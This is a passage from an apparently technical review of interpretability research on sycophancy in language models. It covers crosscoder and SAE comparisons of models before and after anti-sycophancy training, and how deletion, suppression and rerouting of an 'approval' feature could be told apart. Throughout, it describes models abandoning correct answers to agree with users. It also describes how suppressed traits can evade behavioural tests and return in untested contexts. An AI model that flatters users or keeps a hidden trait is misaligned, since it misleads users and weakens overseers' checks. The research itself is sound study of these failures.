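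Some disagreement remains about how often base models reverse correct answers. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) used the same objection and knowledge test as Yao and colleagues. They found that the Llama 3.1 base model reversed 48% of its correct answers, whereas Yao and colleagues found at most 20%. Yao and colleagues counted only replies in which the model still answered with a letter, which might explain part of the difference. Base models don't reliably follow a conversation, so their scores depend heavily on formatting and on which replies the researchers discard.

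All three studies of training stages found that much of the behaviour exists before preference training begins. Yao and colleagues report that Moskvoretskii and colleagues, in another study of OLMo 3, found a direction for sycophancy very early in pretraining, which the post-trained model inherited unchanged. If that holds generally, a crosscoder trained on a base model and an assistant could represent sycophancy with a shared latent, and a search for chat-only latents would miss it.

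### The assistant before correction, after correction, and a control

Comparing an assistant just before and just after anti-sycophancy training is an informative way to study sycophancy. Comparing a base model with an assistant is a poor way, because post-training changes much else. The assistant learns a conversation format, refuses some requests, writes in a different style and holds its answers more firmly. A latent found only in the assistant could reflect any of these changes.

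A third model is needed as a control. Researchers would take the assistant before correction and give it equal training on unrelated data: the same number of examples and steps, similar lengths, the same learning rate and the same training method. Suppose the approval latent has a decoder norm of 1.0 before correction, 0.3 after correction and 0.8 in the control. The part of the drop that is specific to the anti-sycophancy data is

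$$(1.0 - 0.3) - (1.0 - 0.8) = 0.5$$

Without the control, a researcher would attribute the whole 0.7 drop to the anti-sycophancy data. If the norm in the control had also fallen to 0.3, the drop would be a side effect of any further training. A crosscoder can handle all three models at once if each latent has a third decoder vector. A second control could use the same prompts as the anti-sycophancy data with the users' opinions removed, which would show how much of the change comes from learning the task and its wording.

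Another assistant trained from the same base model is a poor substitute for a model's own earlier checkpoint. Huang and Cai looked at which questions a released model gives way on under pressure, as well as how often it gives way. They used other checkpoints to predict which questions these would be, after accounting for how the models answer without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling trained from the same base removed 19%. Two assistants can therefore have similar average scores but give way on quite different questions.

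Researchers should choose prompts on which the earlier model itself is sycophantic, and add some on which the later model is, since fine-tuning may cause sycophancy on new questions. If they take their prompts from a list of another model's failures, the earlier model may resist many of them, leaving little approval-driven behaviour to compare.

Researchers comparing the models also have to decide which tokens to record. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three older open models that reason in writing before they answer. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and checked which answer the model favoured at each point, using a tuned lens, a small trained map that converts a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next word. The models often leaned towards the user's answer before writing anything, but this lean could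 grow or reverse during the reasoning, so a comparison that records only the last token of the prompt would miss these changes. The written reasoning also affects behaviour. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 84% of its correct answers if it replied directly and 21% if it reasoned first.

### A feature for being in a conversation

The closest published work to a crosscoder comparison on sycophancy uses an ordinary SAE. Sun and colleagues suspected that post-training makes a model sycophantic by teaching it that its words are addressed to someone it should satisfy. They call this quality of language addressivity. To find latents for it, they gave the model matched prompts, such as the same text with an instruction either to respond to what the user says or to continue the text. They picked the latent whose average activation differed most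 between the two sets of responses.

The base models also had latents of this kind. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the weights, both base and instruction-tuned models usually became worse at working out who was being addressed in a group conversation. But adding or subtracting the directions during generation changed sycophancy far more reliably in the instruction-tuned models. Sycophancy changed significantly as intended in 58 of 60 comparisons for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and 54 of 60 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0 of 32 and 4 of 32 for their respective base models. Random latents of the same strength had no such effect.

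These tests used separate SAEs for the base and tuned models, so the latents could represent slightly different things. Sun and colleagues therefore took one latent from the base model's SAE and added its direction to both models. They used moral dilemmas in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and factual questions to which the user gave a wrong answer. The table shows how far the latent moved the log-odds towards absolving the writer or agreeing with the user:

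| Model | Moral dilemmas | Wrong factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.74 | 5.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.28 | 1.80 |

They also set the addressivity latent to zero and measured the effect on a separate latent for sycophancy. On the factual questions, the sycophancy latent's activation fell by 98% in the tuned Llama model and rose slightly in the base model. On the dilemmas, it fell by 74% in the tuned Gemma model and 9% in the base model. The exception was Gemma on factual questions, where the sycophancy latent became more active in both models.

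The same direction thus has little effect on sycophancy in a base model but a large effect in the assistant trained from it. Post-training seems to have connected an existing feature to agreement, which is the reverse of rerouting. A crosscoder would probably class such a feature as shared, with similar norms and directions in both models, because only the computations that use it have changed. Anti-sycophancy training could weaken this connection without changing the latent.

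An SAE from the base model can't reveal a feature that post-training created, since its dictionary contains only what the base model represents. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison with a crosscoder. The feature they studied registers that somebody is there, which is information a helpful model needs to hold a conversation. It is not the approval feature itself.

In another experiment, they post-trained Gemma base models with the name "John" in place of the usual "user" label. The resulting 9B model reversed 55% of its correct answers when John objected and 54% when people with other names did. So if the model has an approval mechanism, it probably responds to whoever is speaking rather than to the label used in training.

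### Correcting about 3% of the neurons

Another way to study what training changes is to restrict which parts of the model it can update. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *A Few Bad Neurons*. They ran an SAE on several layers and trained a linear classifier to recognise sycophantic text from the latents. They then mapped the classifier's weights back through the SAE's decoder, selected the roughly 3% of units with the largest weights, and fine-tuned only those units on answers that resist a false belief in the prompt.

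The paper calls these units neurons, but it selects them from a vector with the shape of the input to the MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They therefore appear to be coordinates of the vector that the block reads and writes, not the block's internal neurons.

The results are mixed. Three of the tests offer two answers and count how often the model picks the one that matches the user's views:

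| Subject | Gemma 2 2B before | Gemma 2 2B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology research | 91% | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 99% | 61% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 74% | 86% |

The paper's text describes a decrease on all three subjects, but the politics scores in its tables went up. That increase is hard to reconcile with the removal of a general approval mechanism. The scores of 50% are also ambiguous, because a model could get about 50% on a balanced test with two options either by ignoring the user's views or by always picking the same letter.

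Choosing the units with an SAE was not clearly necessary either. When the researchers trained the classifier on raw activations instead, the smaller model showed a similar pattern, scoring 50% on research, 54% on philosophy and 86% on politics. The published baselines do not include a random 3% of units, which would have shown whether the selection mattered.

O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the model's internals before and after this training. Their approach limits the weight changes to selected units, but those units could have stopped producing an approval feature, learned to cancel it, or changed how the model chooses between two options. Their models would still suit a crosscoder comparison, because a difference at any layer must originate in a known set of weights.

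### Supplying sycophancy during training

Wang and colleagues added a sycophancy direction to a model's activations while training it on sycophantic examples. The model ended up less sycophantic than one trained on the same examples without the added direction. They call this method compensatory feature injection.

The experiments used three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Finding the direction began with each model answering 1,400 requests twice, once with instructions to be sycophantic and once with instructions to be independent. The requests included bad plans, false premises and questionable conduct. The next step was to identify the SAE latent that was, on average, most active in the sycophantic answers relative to the independent ones. This latent represents a property of the model's reply, so it may lie downstream of any feature that encodes what the user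 wants.

Wang and colleagues first checked the latent by steering the models without any training. In the 2B model, adding the latent's direction turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, but subtracting it at the same strength turned only 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent. The larger models showed a similar asymmetry. This may be because sycophantic replies draw on several features, so adding one is enough to produce flattery but subtracting one leaves the others in place. That explanation fits a result in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, where even the closest single latent accounts for only about 14% of the sycophancy direction's squared length.

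For the training experiment, they mixed 1,000 sycophantic examples with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. At every token of the response, they changed the activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \beta\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the sycophancy direction with length 1 and $\beta$ sets the dose. After training they removed the injection and tested the model on 400 new prompts.

A simple calculation shows why a positive dose can leave less sycophancy behind. Suppose that reproducing the sycophantic examples takes a total push of 10 along $\hat{v}$. The weights supply $w$ and the injection supplies $\beta$, so training minimises

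$$(10 - w - \beta)^2$$

and the best value is $w = 10 - \beta$. With no injection, the weights learn the full push of 10. With $\beta = 5$, half of the push is already there, and the weights learn only 5. With $\beta = -5$, the weights have to overcome the injection and learn 15. Once the researchers remove the injection, the model behaves according to $w$ alone. Real training minimises the error in predicting words, not in matching a push, so this argument does not guarantee the result.

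The prediction held at modest doses. In the 35B model, the rate of sycophantic answers was about 86% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 33% with a dose of +5, a reduction of 53.5 percentage points, or 62.0% in relative terms. Negative doses generally left the models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Injecting random directions also reduced sycophancy, which weakens the case that this feature was responsible. Random directions had little effect in the 2B model and more in the 9B model. In the 35B model, they matched or exceeded the reduction from the sycophancy direction at stronger doses. High doses can damage the model's writing, and a broken answer doesn't count as sycophantic, so Wang and colleagues compared positive and negative injections at doses of 1, 2 and 5. In all three models, the difference between positive and negative injections was larger for the sycophancy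 direction than for any of the three random directions. This supports an effect specific to the sycophancy direction, but only within a limited range of doses.

Even a specific effect does not show what the weights learned. Wang and colleagues also injected the direction during the ordinary instruction examples, where the target answers are not meant to be sycophantic. There the injection interferes with producing the target answer, so training encourages the weights to cancel it. The model might have learned less sycophancy, or it might have learned sycophancy along with a component that subtracts the sycophancy direction. The rates of sycophantic answers cannot rule out the second possibility, which is a form of suppression. Researchers could look for such a component with a crosscoder trained on the models with and without injection.

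Compensatory feature injection limits how much sycophancy a model learns from new examples, but it does not remove a trait the model already has. The injected models were not always less sycophantic than their base models. Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with an assistant that has already learned to be sycophantic.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also prevent sycophancy during training, but they leave the feature in place and penalise the model for using it. Their experiments used DPO on preference data that makes models more sycophantic through its overall pattern, even though no single example need reveal it. They add a term to the ordinary training loss:

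$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(h, v)^2\right]$$

Here $\nu$ measures how strongly the model's preference for one response over the other depends on the sycophancy direction $v$. In the toy model, a late layer read agreement as the third number minus the first. Moving one unit along the approval direction (0, 1, 1) changes that value by 1. The penalty would push this change towards zero without having to alter the activation.

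This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a newly fitted linear classifier could still detect the concept afterwards. The result looks like deliberate rerouting, although Fel and colleagues caution that a training objective does not determine what happens inside the model. If interventions confirmed the rerouting, these models would be valuable for testing crosscoders, because researchers would already know that the feature had survived and only its use had changed.

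### The state of the direct evidence

No published study appears to have compared a model before and after anti-sycophancy training with a crosscoder or an SAE. The work on addressivity compares base models with assistants. O'Brien and colleagues use an SAE to choose what to train, and Wang and colleagues use one to choose what to inject, but neither group uses an SAE to examine what the training changed.

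The closest direct evidence comes from Pandey's DPO experiment, which included a sham DPO run as a control. The model's internal signal that a claim is false remained after training. Pandey also traced this signal to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on plain factual questions. The heads therefore help the model resist the user rather than agree with them.

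Pandey found that the same heads kept their role through a much larger change, Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which cut sycophancy tenfold. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations had a larger effect in the newer model, where it raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. The update may have given the model's knowledge of the error more influence over its answer, which would reduce sycophancy even if an approval feature remained at full strength. But Meta changed many things at once, and there is no version of Llama 3.1 with the same amount of extra training on unrelated data to use as a control.

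The other direct measurement, by Irpan and colleagues, compares whole activations and does not isolate a single feature.

The missing comparison could be made with small models. Mytsyk and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning method to five open assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters and assessed the results by the models' answers. Each assistant provides a before-and-after pair only slightly larger than the Gemma 2 2B pair in the open crosscoder replication. With a matched control for each pair, researchers could check whether the same kind of change appears in all five models or whether each becomes less sycophantic in its own way.

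## How would deletion, suppression and rerouting look in a crosscoder?

Before running such a comparison, researchers would need to know what each kind of change looks like in a crosscoder. A toy model illustrates the predictions, but none of its numbers come from a real network.

When a user makes a wrong claim, the earlier model writes an approval feature of strength 1 into the residual stream by layer 12. The model reads the feature at layer 20 and computes an agreement score:

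$$\text{score} = 3 \times (\text{approval strength at layer 20}) - 2$$

A positive score makes the model agree and a negative score makes it correct the user. The −2 stands for everything that favours the correct answer. The earlier model scores 3 × 1 − 2 = +1, so it agrees. Training could stop this in three ways:

- Deletion: the later model doesn't write the feature, so its strength is 0 at both layers.
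- Suppression: the later model still writes the feature at strength 1 by layer 12. Between the two layers, a component that training added writes −1 in the same direction, which leaves 0 at layer 20.
- Rerouting: the strength stays at 1 at both layers, but the weight of 3 becomes 0.

All three later models score −2, but they differ on prompts where the suppressing component is inactive. On those prompts, the suppressed model's feature reaches layer 20 at full strength and the score returns to +1.

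Real networks contain components that cancel what earlier layers wrote. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head makes that prediction weaker. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. Ordinary pretraining produced the head, which suggests that a model may already have a weak suppressor before anti-sycophancy training, and that the training would only need to strengthen it. The head isn't evidence that fine-tuning adds new suppressors.

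### What the crosscoder would show at each layer

Suppose researchers train one crosscoder at layer 12 and another at layer 20. Both are ideal, meaning that each has a latent for the approval feature alone and neither makes errors such as Complete Shrinkage. The numbers in brackets are relative norm differences.

| What training did | Later model's strength, layer 12 | Approval latent, layer 12 | Later model's strength, layer 20 | Approval latent, layer 20 | Score |
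|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | shared (0.5) | 1 | shared (0.5) | +1 |
| Deletion | 0 | earlier-only (0) | 0 | earlier-only (0) | −2 |
| Suppression | 1 | shared (0.5) | 0 | earlier-only (0) | −2 |
| Rerouting | 1 | shared (0.5) | 1 | shared (0.5) | −2 |

Suppression looks like deletion at layer 20 and like no change at layer 12. Rerouting doesn't show up at either layer, because a crosscoder compares activations and rerouting changes the weights that take those activations as input.

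The choice of layer can therefore decide the conclusion, but Lindsey and colleagues, Minder and colleagues, and Kassem and colleagues all compared fine-tuned models at a single middle layer by default. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. If anti-sycophancy training does the same, a crosscoder at the middle layer would often show a shared approval latent, but not whether the upper layers cancelled the feature or stopped using it. The layer can also be too low. At layer 8, the toy model has not yet written the feature, so the crosscoder would have no approval latent.

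Rerouting must change the activations somewhere above layer 20, since the two models give different answers. A crosscoder at layer 24 might find a feature for "I am about to agree" in the earlier model only. But deletion and suppression would produce the same difference there, so this finding would confirm that the behaviour changed without showing which of the three mechanisms changed it.

Some forms of rerouting do show up in the decoder vectors. Training could keep the weight of 3 but rotate the feature's direction at layer 20 by 90 degrees, so that the later computation no longer responds to it. The two decoder vectors would still have equal norms, but their cosine similarity would be 0. A high cosine similarity isn't evidence against rerouting, though, because training can also reroute by changing the weight, which doesn't affect the direction.

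Researchers have to model the computation to see a changed weight. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoder features to represent what fine-tuning changed in the MLP blocks and traces how these features affect the answer. In the toy model, reducing the weight from 3 to 0 is equivalent to adding a computation that reads the approval feature and subtracts 3 from the score. Suppression also adds a computation, but it subtracts 1 from the approval feature. With an adapter, researchers could in principle tell these apart by where the new computation writes, provided that training made the change in an MLP block.

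### Suppression that works only in some contexts

The table assumes that the suppressor is always active. A suppressor that learned to recognise the training prompts would be active on only some wrong claims. A crosscoder can't easily represent this, because each latent has a single activation strength per token, shared by both models.

Suppose that the suppressor is active on 60% of the tokens where the earlier model has the approval feature. At layer 20, the later model's strength is 0 on those tokens and 1 on the remaining 40%. If the crosscoder has only one approval latent, which is active at strength 1 on all of them, the best decoder vector for the later model has the average length, 0.4. The relative norm difference is then

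$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.4 - 1}{1}\right) = 0.2$$

Training that weakened the feature to 0.4 on every prompt would give the same number. The two models would behave very differently, because the weakened model scores 3 × 0.4 − 2 = −0.8 everywhere, while the suppressed model still agrees with the user on 40% of the tokens. Reconstruction errors can distinguish the two cases, but only if researchers compare the errors across different kinds of prompts. After uniform weakening, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature correctly on every token. With the part-time suppressor, it overestimates the later model's feature by 0.4 where the suppressor is active and underestimates it by 0.6 elsewhere.

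The more reliable a suppressor is, the easier it is to mistake for deletion. If it is active on 95% of the tokens, the later model's decoder vector has length 0.05 and the relative norm difference is 0.025, well inside the earlier-only class. Sycophancy returns on prompts in the remaining 5%.

With room for two latents, the crosscoder can describe the 60% case correctly, using an earlier-only latent for the tokens where the suppressor is active and a shared latent for the rest. It can also describe the case exactly with an earlier-only latent active on all the tokens and a later-only latent active on the 40% where the suppressor is inactive. This is Latent Decoupling again, and BatchTopK again favours the correct description. Here both descriptions use two latents in total, so the misleading one saves no latents, even in a small dictionary.

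A real suppressor would probably be more gradual. It might leave 10% of the feature when a professor states a wrong sum, half of it when a user hints at an opinion, and all of it when the prompt is in another language. The crosscoder could then split the approval feature into several latents, some shared, some earlier-only and some in between. The rarest contexts contribute the least to the training loss, so the crosscoder is most likely to lack a latent for the prompts on which suppression fails.

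### Exclusive latents without exclusive features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' work on the symmetry between exclusive latents shows how changes of context can look like gains and losses. Their first artificial data contained features that truly belonged to one model, and the crosscoder assigned exclusive latents in the true proportions, with more going to the model that had more features of its own. So the crosscoder did not create the symmetry by itself. The amount of chat text in the training data didn't explain it either. When they removed the conversations, the real models had about 20% fewer exclusive latents, but the numbers on the two sides remained similar.

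They then drew all the artificial features from one common pool, so that both models had every feature. Each feature had a co-activation probability, ranging from 0 (it activated independently in each model) to 1 (it always activated in both together). The crosscoder represented features with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in matching numbers for each model, even though both models had those features.

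Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens in each model, and only 20 of them are the same. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, reconstruct it perfectly. A single shared latent would have to be active on all 180 distinct tokens, and it would be wrong about one of the models on 160 of them.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this setup a crude mock-up of what fine-tuning might do, and it doesn't show that real exclusive latents arise the same way. It also differs from suppression because each model had the feature on some tokens where the other lacked it. Suppression only removes the feature, so the later model has it on a subset of the earlier model's tokens. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, suppression should therefore produce earlier-only latents with no later-only partners. An earlier-only latent and a later-only latent with the same direction would suggest that training had moved the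 feature to different text.

### When training does several things at once

Gradient descent can combine the three mechanisms. Suppose training weakens the approval feature to 0.6 at layer 12, adds a component that subtracts another 0.4, and reduces the weight from 3 to 2. The strength at layer 20 is then 0.2 and the score is 2 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.6, so the model corrects the user almost as firmly as when training uses only one mechanism. The relative norm difference at layer 12 is 0.3, which is outside every class. At layer 20 it is 0.1, which barely counts as earlier-only, so a researcher who looked only at that layer would report a deletion.

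One might hope to say how much each change contributed to the total drop of 2.6, but the answer depends on the order of the calculation:

| Order of the calculation | Due to weakening | Due to suppression | Due to rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening, then suppression, then rerouting | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Rerouting, then weakening, then suppression | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Rerouting looks negligible if it comes last, because little of the feature is left to reroute. A crosscoder can measure the strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, but it provides no information about the weight.

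Behavioural tests can also miss the suppressor when the change is mixed. If the suppressor is inactive in this example, the score rises from −1.6 to 2 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.8, which is still negative, so sycophancy does not return. The model therefore passes a test that a purely suppressed model would fail.

Some evidence suggests that preference training has mixed effects in real models. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The training data rewarded generally good answers and did not target sycophancy. They used crosscoders to sort the latents into those exclusive to one model and those that training preserved, amplified, weakened or rotated to a new direction. Most of the earlier models' latents survived under every method.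 DPO tended to rotate shared latents, while a related method, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), tended to weaken them. A method's effects could also differ between models. For example, ORPO greatly reduced the activation of one tracked SAE latent in the Llama and Qwen models, but not in SmolLM3.

The rotation is a good reason to check cosines as well as norms, because several groups have used DPO against sycophancy. But Sinha and colleagues ran no interventions, and they describe their evidence as diagnostic rather than causal. Some of the weakening may also be damage, since the Llama model's average score on a general test of conversation fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO.

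Their crosscoders also used activations averaged over three neighbouring layers, which could make suppression look like weakening. If a suppressor acted between the first and second layers, the approval strengths at the three layers would be 1, 0 and 0. These average to 0.33, so the latent would appear to have kept a third of its strength at a single layer.

### Which patterns favour which explanation

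Deletion is the best explanation when the approval latent is earlier-only at every layer where the earlier model has the feature, on every kind of prompt, and no later-only latent points in a similar direction. The main alternative is a suppressor that acts below the lowest layer compared. If the later model writes the feature at layer 10 and cancels it at layer 11, every crosscoder from layer 12 upwards gives the same result as after deletion. Adding a crosscoder at layer 10 would show that the later model still writes the feature. In the extreme case, one part of a block writes the feature and another part of the same block cancels it exactly. The feature then never appears in the residual stream, and suppression can be distinguished from deletion only by examining the weights.

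A latent that is shared at a low layer and earlier-only at a higher one suggests suppression, but the feature may instead have failed to move between tokens. In a real model, it might first appear on the user's claim, and an attention head might then copy it to the token where the answer begins. If training disabled that copying, the feature would be shared on the claim at layer 12 and earlier-only on the answer at layer 20, even though nothing had cancelled it. Researchers can largely avoid this confusion by following a single token. Whatever one layer adds to a token's residual stream stays there unless another layer offsets it, so a fall from 1 to 0 on the same token requires some form of cancellation.

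They would also need to check that the feature persists up to the higher layer in the earlier model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a single model, most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some fading is therefore normal, and only a difference in fading between the two models is evidence of what training did.

Rerouting is the hardest to support. It typically appears as an unchanged approval latent in a model that no longer agrees, but training might have produced the same pattern by strengthening the correct answer. If the −2 in the toy score became −5, the later model would score 3 × 1 − 5 = −2 without any change to the feature or its weight. Stronger pressure would distinguish the two cases. If an insistent user raised the approval strength to 2, the rerouted model would still score −2, but the other would score 3 ×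 2 − 5 = +1 and agree. It is also possible that the latent never caused the agreement and the real mechanism involves a feature that the crosscoder missed. The unchanged latent would then be unrelated to the change in behaviour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise the same doubt about crosscoder comparisons in general. They show that latents can identify expected differences in behaviour, but leave open whether these reflect real differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

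### Crosscoders that span several layers

Since suppression shows up as a difference between layers, an obvious improvement is to train one crosscoder on several layers of both models. Each latent then has a decoder vector for every combination of model and layer. With layers 12 and 20 of two models, the approval latent has four norms:

| Change | Earlier model, layer 12 | Earlier model, layer 20 | Later model, layer 12 | Later model, layer 20 |
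|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rerouting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two separate crosscoders, researchers would have to show that the latent shared at layer 12 and the latent missing at layer 20 represent the same feature. Comparing the latents' directions may not be enough, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature's direction often changes substantially from layer to layer, even while the feature remains strong. A multi-layer crosscoder identifies a feature by the text on which it is active, so the feature's direction can change between layers.

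Lindsey and colleagues showed that this design is feasible by training a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, which gave every latent 30 decoder norms. But in their tests on a single model, a crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

A suppressor that acts only some of the time would split the approval feature here too, into one latent with the suppression pattern and another with the rerouting pattern, which is also the pattern of no change. To choose between them, the encoder has to read layer 20, where the suppressor has already acted. Barez and colleagues describe causal crosscoders, which read only from the current layer and those below it, as the model itself does. If a latent in a causal crosscoder read from layer 12, it would have to predict whether the suppressor would act.

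Ordinary multi-layer crosscoders may have this problem as well. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained them on eight layers of four small models and measured how many layers each latent really uses. Their measure is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell}{\max_{\ell} s_\ell}$$

which is 1 if a single layer accounts for everything and 8 if all the layers count equally. When $s_\ell$ was the decoder norm at layer $\ell$, the average in the 410-million-parameter model Pythia was above 7. They then defined $s_\ell$ as the relative change in the latent's strength after they zeroed the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$. This time the average was only about 2. The latents helped to reconstruct nearly every layer, but their strengths depended on one or two.

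This matters for suppression because an approval latent that depends only on layer 12 would be active whether or not the suppressor acted in a later layer. Its decoder vector for the later model at layer 20 would again be an average over contexts.

Standard multi-layer crosscoders might not find an approval latent at all. In one trained on Gemma 2 2B, a judge model classified 405 latents as representing a meaning and 6,624 as responding to surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. Demou and colleagues' improved design ties the weights of different layers together and hides random layers from the encoder during training. With this design, the counts were 3,319 and 4,153. They acknowledge that the judge is not always reliable on this distinction, and they tested the design only within single models. Hiding layers could even be a disadvantage when comparing two models, because it rewards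 latents whose strength the encoder can work out from any layer, and a suppressed feature's strength at layer 12 is a poor guide to its strength at layer 20.

A crosscoder trained on the input and output of a single MLP block could help to find the suppressor itself. Lindsey and colleagues trained one whose encoder reads only the residual stream before the block and whose decoders reconstruct both that activation and the block's output. If researchers trained one like this on the later model at the suppressing block, the approval latent's decoder vector for the block's output should point roughly opposite to its decoder vector for the input. The earlier model's block should not produce this opposing output, unless it already contained a weaker suppressor.

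The same crosscoder could show what triggers the suppressor. Lindsey and colleagues estimate how strongly an input latent drives a newly computed one by multiplying the input latent's strength by the dot product of its decoder vector and the new latent's encoder vector. If the main inputs were latents for academic titles or for a choice between "Agree" and "Disagree", rather than the approval latent, suppression would probably fail on prompts without such titles or choices. This analysis covers only MLP blocks, so it would miss a suppressor in an attention head, like the one in GPT-2 Small.

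## Has earlier fine-tuning removed unwanted behaviour or suppressed it?

Without a direct comparison for sycophancy, the closest evidence is how fine-tuning changed other behaviours. Later papers often cite two studies, one of artificial counting tasks and one of toxic language, as evidence that fine-tuning suppresses old behaviour rather than removing it. What survived the training differed between the two studies.

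### A wrapper around counting

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers so they would know exactly which skills a model had. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a and adding one.

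After this training, the model did badly at its old task of counting a's. To find out whether the skill was gone, the researchers deleted the neurons whose removal most improved performance on that task. When they had fine-tuned at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back, and accuracy on the new task fell. They call the small transformation that these neurons perform a wrapper. On a string with three a's and four b's, the model still counts 3, the wrapper turns this into 4, and deleting the wrapper gives 3 again. The researchers used the old task to choose the neurons, but choosing which 15 neurons to delete is unlikely to teach a model to count.

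Jain and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations after each layer. In most settings, these classifiers could recover the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the original. The capability therefore persisted by their definition, which requires that a linear readout can recover the correct answer at some layer. This is closer to rerouting than to suppression, because nothing had cancelled the count and later neurons used it for a different answer. Calling suppression an "inhibitory wrapper" can hide this difference, because the wrapper in the counting experiment doesn't inhibit anything.

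The paper reports an exception in models with little earlier training in counting b's. When these were fine-tuned at a learning rate ten times higher, the classifiers became worse at detecting the number of a's, so some of the old information had probably been lost.

In the third test, Jain and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models on their old task, a method they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had practised both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had barely practised b, which showed the clearest wrapper, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that was good at counting b and had to learn to count a needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The models with the clearest wrapper therefore had the smallest advantage over a model learning the task afresh.

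A test on simple English stories gave similar results. Models learned to write stories with features such as foreshadowing or a twist, and the researchers then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Classifiers could still detect twists from the activations, though less well at the higher learning rate. With one method, the share of stories with a twist was 12% after fine-tuning and rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. Another method, fine-tuning only on stories without twists, still left twists in 44% or 69% of stories, depending on the learning rate. Because those models had never stopped writing twists, the quick return of the behaviour is only weak evidence that it had been suppressed.

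### Toxic vectors that stay but fire less

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training on natural language. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, less toxic. Their analysis concentrates on the MLP blocks. Leaving out constant terms, a block's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

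Each neuron $i$ has two weight vectors, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron fires on the activation $x$, through the nonlinear function $\sigma$. The neuron then adds its value vector to the residual stream.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, they trained a linear classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones and picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's. Many of these vectors promote swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of them while the model generated text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect the output.

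DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before training. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a shift in the residual stream away from the activations that trigger these neurons.

Suppose a toxic neuron has $k \cdot x = 2$ on some prompt, and the offset lowers this to 0.5. If $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron adds a quarter as much of its value vector as before. Lee and colleagues made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times longer, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. In the example, this would turn 0.5 into 5, more than the original 2. The intervention therefore more than compensates for the offset, but doesn't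 remove it. It shows that the value vectors can still produce toxic text, but not that the offset was the only thing suppressing them.

In this case the weight vectors persisted, but the activations they contribute became weaker. This form of suppression happens before the model writes the feature, whereas the suppressor in the earlier toy model cancelled a feature that was already there. Because of this difference, if the offset had completely stopped the toxic neurons from activating, the crosscoder would have shown a deletion even though every weight needed to compute the toxic feature was still in place.

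### Small shifts in many neurons

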